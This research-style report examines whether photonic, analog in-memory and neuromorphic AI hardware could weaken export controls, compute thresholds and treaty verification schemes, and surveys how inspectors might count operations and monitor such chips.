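Training needs more precision than inference because each step usually changes a weight only slightly. A 3-bit memory element has eight levels, so the smallest change it can store is one-seventh of its range, and smaller corrections are lost. Lightmatter says that the energy needed for photonic computation rises exponentially with precision. Its engineers therefore give each block of numbers a shared scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.02, the processor multiplies the whole block by 50, does the analog calculation and divides the result by 50. They also amplify the analog result before converting it, so that small differences survive. These methods worked for inference on small models. Zuo and colleagues' slicing can restore much more precision, but it requires many extra analog operations.

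Kalinin and colleagues keep the signal analog until it settles, which avoids most conversions between analog and digital and makes the calculation more tolerant of noise. The method suits networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, whereas most language models pass data through many different layers. They point out that some language models with billions of parameters reuse layers, but their own hardware has not run one.

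Changing the weights is a more basic problem for training, which updates them after every step. Even running a language model involves some multiplications without fixed weights, because attention, which relates words in a text to one another, multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes an optical unit that can change both matrices quickly. The unit's projected efficiency is 9.52 TOPS per watt with fixed weights and 4.60 when both matrices change.

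Using optics for the part of training that can stay fixed can reduce the rewriting. Live in the Future describes an experiment with direct feedback alignment, a training method that sends the final error to each layer through a fixed random matrix. A light-scattering material can supply that matrix permanently. The network's weights must still change, so the optics do only part of the training.

Memory capacity limits these processors even when the arithmetic is fast. At full speed, Lightmatter's processor performs about 33 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. If it used each one-byte weight only once, memory would have to deliver 33,000 GB/s, about five times the DRAM bandwidth limit in the January 2026 export policy. Reusing weights reduces the bandwidth needed, but the model must still be stored somewhere. Lightmatter describes scalable memory as a "significant and unresolved challenge".

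NorthPole avoids external memory by keeping weights on the chip, with 192 megabytes per card. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would need about 2,600 cards for its weights alone, and training would also have to store intermediate values and updates. Kalinin and colleagues propose adding more optical modules, and estimate that 0.1 billion to 2 billion weights would take 50 to 1,000 modules, each about 4 centimeters across.

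Frontier training also requires thousands of processors to exchange results quickly. Lightmatter and Lightelligence now put much of their effort into using light to carry data between chips. Lightmatter presents its photonic processor as a look ahead and says today's problem is "interconnecting millions of chips". Li (2026), in *WAIC 2026*, reports that Lightelligence similarly argues that the main challenge has shifted from faster chips to moving data across large GPU clusters. These products could make GPU clusters more powerful without replacing the GPUs.

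Software is a smaller obstacle for inference than for training. Liu and colleagues say that today's AI software, number formats and training methods suit digital hardware, and they recommend using photonic cores for the large matrix multiplications and electronics for the rest. Lightmatter's processor works with PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard programming tools for neural networks. But its engineers had to control and stabilize roughly a million photonic elements individually. Liu and colleagues also list manufacturing yield, packaging and long-term precision as unsolved problems, and propose developing the optics, electronics and testing methods together.

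### Older factories and advanced parts

US manufacturing controls concentrate on factories that make advanced chips. For logic chips, that means factories using non-planar transistors or processes labelled 16/14 nanometers or below. PACE's 28-nanometer control chip and Peking University's 40-nanometer memory use older processes. Microsoft's prototype doesn't need an advanced chip for its optical loop. Kalinin and colleagues built it from consumer-grade technologies, including liquid-crystal modulators and commercial amplifiers.

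A country without the most advanced lithography machines could still make analog arrays and optical parts, which supports part of the escape claim. Chip factories in China already work at 28 and 40 nanometers. But some of their equipment and replacement parts come from abroad, so even an older process may still depend on foreign suppliers.

In its January 2025 foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) uses a similar cutoff to decide which logic chips to presume are controlled AI chips. BIS adopted the presumption because customers could misstate a chip's performance, whereas a factory can immediately verify which process it used.

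The rule could cover photonic devices with a low TPP, such as Lightmatter's processor, whose TPP is less than a quarter of the 4,800 threshold. The processor's 12-nanometer control chips are advanced enough to trigger the presumption, and its 50 billion transistors exceed the 30-billion limit for overcoming it. They also exceed the limits for packages without high-bandwidth memory, which are 35 billion from 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The exporter would need to rely on the designer's status to overcome the presumption.

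BIS counts transistors by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter, so its controls could also cover analog chips with very few of them. On a process that fits 40 million, the count for a 750-square-millimeter die reaches 30 billion whether it holds dense logic or a sparse analog array. The actual number of transistors in the hypothetical 1,024 × 1,024 array would therefore not determine whether the controls cover it.

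A complete AI system needs parts that older factories can't make. Lightmatter's server holds up to eight photonic processors, two Intel Xeon processors and conventional electronic memory. The most useful memory for training is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit close to the processor. The US has restricted HBM exports since December 2024. The foundry rule also widened the definition of advanced DRAM to include dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through stacked chips. These controls cover memory for a large photonic system as much as memory for a GPU cluster.

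Photonic hardware also depends on packaging. PACE places its optical and electronic chips within micrometers of each other, and Lightmatter stacks them vertically. Liu and colleagues expect future systems to use through-silicon vias and hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly through very small metal contacts. Doing the arithmetic with light reduces the need for advanced transistors in one part of the system but makes precise assembly more important.

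### Photonics as China's way around the controls

In June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened a photonic computing laboratory with Lightelligence. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) called the technology a "strategic workaround" to US export controls. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, was more cautious. He described photonics as an important route to breakthroughs in computing power, but said researchers must solve fundamental scientific problems before it reaches its theoretical performance (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*).

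*China team cuts 3D optical chip production time from hours to seconds* (Kong, 2026) reports a method that makes many three-dimensional optical structures in parallel. Faster production could lower the cost of photonic parts, but it wouldn't give them more memory or precision.

Optical links may help Chinese developers sooner than optical arithmetic will. Lightelligence says it jointly launched a system in 2025 that uses optical connections and switches to join GPUs into one large machine. Such links could help a developer combine many weaker domestic chips when the strongest foreign ones are unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* treats photonics as a US-China trade issue because of interconnects. This approach still needs large numbers of digital processors, and therefore factories that can make them.

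## What do governance writers say about durability and about monitoring non-digital compute?

Governance writers have said little about non-digital hardware. Sastry and colleagues discussed it briefly in a footnote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to build oversight into chips, does not systematically cover neuromorphic, optical or quantum computing. But existing arguments about the durability of compute rules apply to such hardware, and at least one recent draft treaty would cover much of it.

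### Why compute governance may weaken over time

Sastry and colleagues named three conditions that make compute governance more effective: a given level of AI capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using that much compute requires a large data center. Long-run trends are slowly weakening all three. Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, better chips make each operation cheaper, and new training methods may let developers spread one run across several smaller sites. They added that the facts behind the concentrated supply chain "could change over time".

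Their main defense distinguishes absolute from relative capability. A model as good as GPT-4 gets cheaper to train every year, so governments gradually lose control over who has one. But as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best models of any given year will probably come from a few developers with enormous resources, and governments can regulate those developers through their compute. On this view, compute policy mostly delays the spread of a capability, and society should use the delay to build defenses.

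Sastry and colleagues considered the effect of new hardware in a six-sentence footnote. They judged neuromorphic chips useful mainly for inference and likely to need the silicon supply chain in the short term. They called optical computing mostly speculative and did not mention analog in-memory computing. They concluded that new hardware might improve efficiency, but that developing AI would still take computational power.

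The judgment about neuromorphic chips has held up. Optical computing is no longer so speculative, since Lightmatter and Lightelligence have working processors. Neither company has shown that its processor can train a frontier model. The conclusion doesn't show that governments will still be able to control compute, because compute could remain essential to AI, and so worth controlling, but become harder to find, count or withhold.

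Sastry and colleagues also recognized that controls can become less effective sooner because denying chips to a country gives it a reason to build a supply chain without US involvement. They thought building one would be extremely difficult but possible over time. China's interest in photonics as a way around the chip controls fits that prediction. To keep rules up to date, Sastry and colleagues recommended that regulators review thresholds and lists of controlled technologies at least once a year.

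### Disputes about training-compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations".

Most critics of such thresholds argue that compute predicts risk poorly. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the case against them in a 2024 paper on their limits as a governance strategy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but argues that it may be the only workable one until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well. If a rule only requires developers to register, a company wrongly covered by it just has some extra paperwork. Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 framework, takes a similar position. In *Training Compute Thresholds*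 (2024), Heim and Koessler describe thresholds as one tool among many and call for research on combining them with capability tests or numbers of users.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises an objection that bears more directly on unconventional hardware. Developers can often improve a finished model's answers by giving it more compute while it runs, though some models stop improving long before they have used all of it. A model trained below a compute threshold may therefore perform like one trained above it. Most analog and neuromorphic designs are for inference, so if they made inference much cheaper, they could raise a model's abilities without adding to its training compute.

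Regulators will probably have to revise their compute thresholds anyway. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Regulators could also use the revision to clarify what counts as an operation.

### Counting operations in a circuit that settles

Developers usually estimate training compute in one of two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. The other is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by 6. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, about two when the model processes the token and about four when backpropagation calculates the corrections. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,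 just above the EU threshold.

Either method can work for a crossbar or an interferometer mesh, where each pass performs a known number of multiply-accumulates. The legal wording fits less well because an electric current is neither an integer nor a floating-point number, so a developer could argue that analog training involves no countable operations. California's wording would cover training with 4-bit integers, which NorthPole uses, while the EU's arguably would not. But the EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing that risk.

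Operations are harder to count when a circuit settles into an answer instead of working through steps. Suppose an analog circuit of the kind built at Peking University solves 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns. For N equations, a digital computer using standard elimination needs about ⅔N³ operations, or 667 million. A digital method that improves an initial guess over ten rounds, with one matrix-vector multiplication per round, needs about 10 × 2N², or 20 million. The circuit uses neither method, so an official who wants a number must choose one for comparison, and in this example the choice changes the total 33-fold.

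The training method matters too, because the factor of 6 assumes backpropagation. The forward-forward algorithm and equilibrium propagation would each need their own factor.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has one of the more explicit rules for counting operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. This would settle how to treat numbers split into low-precision slices. Zuo and colleagues, for example, used 96 analog multiplications to do the work of one, and all 96 would count. But the rule still depends on discrete operations, and a circuit that computes by settling into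 a steady state doesn't perform any.

Kashif and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a chip that keeps learning in use has no separate training phase. The MIRI draft partly deals with this by defining a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. For small devices, the running total of operations hardly matters. A device performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as an H100, would have to learn without a break for 317 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Continuous learning becomes a problem for thresholds mainly in large clusters, or when many devices pool what they have learned.

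### How verification proposals define a covered chip

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article, describes a common failure in which a technology rule relies on a proxy that stops serving its purpose when the technology changes in an unforeseen way. The analog clause in the 2022 export rule shows that regulators can sometimes plan for changes in technology.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) use the US export-control criteria to define AI chips, for simplicity. The uncertainty over the word "digital" in ECCN 3A090 would therefore carry over to any international agreement based on their definition. They warn that frontier AI may not always require specialized hardware, and leave a full analysis of what should count as an AI chip to later work.

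The later MIRI draft defines AI chips as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations, and allows for other hardware that people could effectively repurpose. It does not require the chips to be digital, but it does treat them as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which are made with processes at least as advanced as 28 nanometers. That threshold would cover PACE's 28-nanometer control chip but not Peking University's 40-nanometer memory. The accompanying commentary is broader and calls for monitoring any sufficiently large group of chips that could train or run AI, a conflict that a final treaty would have to resolve.

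Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. The capacity limit is a TPP of 253,184, which 51 of the hypothetical 1,024 × 1,024 arrays would exceed. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would be almost irrelevant, because each array holds about a megabyte of weights and more than 1.2 million arrays would be needed to reach the limit.

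Scher and colleagues expect their definitions to need updating. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

Two other provisions would help with hardware that inspectors do not understand. If inspectors could not confirm that AI hardware was being used only as permitted, its owner would have to switch it off. If they could not track a factory's AI chips, the factory would have to stop making them. Both rules would put the burden on whoever wanted to use an unfamiliar processor.

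The draft also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on advances in making them. Scher and colleagues reason that efficient chips make data centers easier to hide, and that oversight depends on chip manufacturing staying complex and centralized. These limits would probably cover work on photonic AI processors. They are the most direct response to the durability problem, but they would also hold back energy savings unrelated to evading oversight. Scher and colleagues also concede that their agreement would not withstand a new approach to AI that needed far less computation.

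*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND that Heim coauthored, focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. That assessment could naturally be extended to unfamiliar hardware.

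Broader definitions can bring more devices under monitoring, which raises privacy concerns. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-center AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, and wanted governments to leave the rest alone to protect privacy. With a cluster limit like MIRI's, a treaty can define chips broadly without requiring monitoring of every device that contains one.

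### Which of the four properties would survive?

The results below come from applying Sastry and colleagues' four properties to each kind of hardware. They are inferences from the documented devices, not published findings.

| Property | Digital neuromorphic | Analog in-memory | Photonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Weaker if energy savings hold at scale | Weaker if energy savings hold at scale | Mostly survives at present efficiency |
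| Excludability | Survives | Survives, and trained models may be harder to copy | Survives |
| Quantifiability | Survives | Survives except in settling circuits | Survives except in settling circuits and fixed optics |
| Supply-chain concentration | Survives for the fastest chips | Weaker for the arrays | Weaker for the optics, but survives for memory and advanced electronics |

How easily a data center can be detected depends largely on how much power it draws. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but call detection at 1,000 "unclear". Ten thousand H100s draw about 12.8 megawatts. Hardware that did the same work on a tenth of the power would draw about 1.3 megawatts, as much as 1,000 H100s. That saving is hypothetical for frontier work, and Lightmatter's processor is less efficient than current GPUs.

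A data center using this hardware may need less power but not a smaller building, because Microsoft's optical design and NorthPole would need so many modules or cards to hold a large model. But purchases could be harder to interpret. Scher and colleagues suggest recognizing AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, which an analog array might not have. Telecommunications companies also buy lasers and modulators, so an order for those parts would be weaker evidence of AI computing than an order for GPUs.

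Any kind of processor would still be excludable, and mortal computation could extend excludability to trained models. Sastry and colleagues regard the release of model weights as a serious threat to compute governance, since anyone who has them can avoid the cost of training. Weights tuned to the flaws of one analog chip would be much less useful to a thief with a different chip, though the thief could still copy the model's behavior through distillation.

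Of the properties that chip-based governance relies on, the concentrated supply chain is most at risk, because older factories can make analog arrays and many optical parts. Controls on memory and packaging would remain useful as long as large systems depended on them.

### What inspectors could measure

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work do not depend on how a chip computes, so a change of hardware should affect them least. The other three are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use.

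The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggests on-chip reporting through a separate compliance processor, which checks instructions before they reach the main processor, and counters that record activity. A crossbar may have no comparable instruction stream, but most unconventional processors have digital electronics around them that could do the reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cautions that such mechanisms work only if their components resist tampering, which requires more research even for ordinary chips.

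Inspectors could measure analog compute using the converters that limit its efficiency. In the hypothetical array, every output reading follows 1,024 multiply-accumulates, so a tamper-resistant counter on the converters would give an accurate total of operations. This method would not work on Microsoft's optical computer, because the signal can go around its loop about 320 times for each reading.

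Baker and colleagues would use power meters to check that a site's declared workloads add up to the total computation implied by its power use. This requires a model of how much power a given workload should draw, and they list building one as an open problem. Inspectors would need a new model for each type of processor. Spiking chips might suit the method well, since their energy use rises with the number of events they process.

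Another check is to rerun part of a declared workload and compare the results. Analog noise would prevent exact matches, so inspectors would have to accept small differences, which a cheater could exploit. If a model worked properly only on the chip it was trained on, inspectors would also have to run the test on that chip, at its owner's facility.

Testing delivered performance avoids many of these difficulties because it measures what the hardware can do. Kashif and colleagues propose that manufacturers publish the energy used per output on a standard benchmark. That figure could be combined with a site's power use to estimate the site's output. In the comparison they cite, NorthPole produced 42.19 tokens per joule and an H100 produced 0.58. At those rates, a megawatt would produce about 42 million tokens per second on NorthPole cards and 580,000 on H100s. An inspector who assumed the site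 used GPUs could therefore underestimate its output by a factor of 73.

Efficiency results depend heavily on the choice of test. In that comparison, NorthPole handled 28 requests at once and the H100 only one, although GPUs are usually much more efficient with many requests. By Kashif and colleagues' figures, Loihi 2 is between 4,000 and 12,000 times as efficient as a GPU at recognizing handwritten digits, but this is almost no guide to its efficiency on language models. A useful benchmark would have to resemble the work that the rule is meant to limit, and include training if the rule limits training.

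For chips that learn in use, Kashif and colleagues also propose monitoring a weight-change ratio, the share of a chip's connections whose weights the learning rule has modified in a given period. A sudden rise could reveal new learning or tampering without exposing the weights. But the ratio does not show how large the changes were or what the model learned. Weights on analog chips can also drift on their own, and the ratio does not count those changes.
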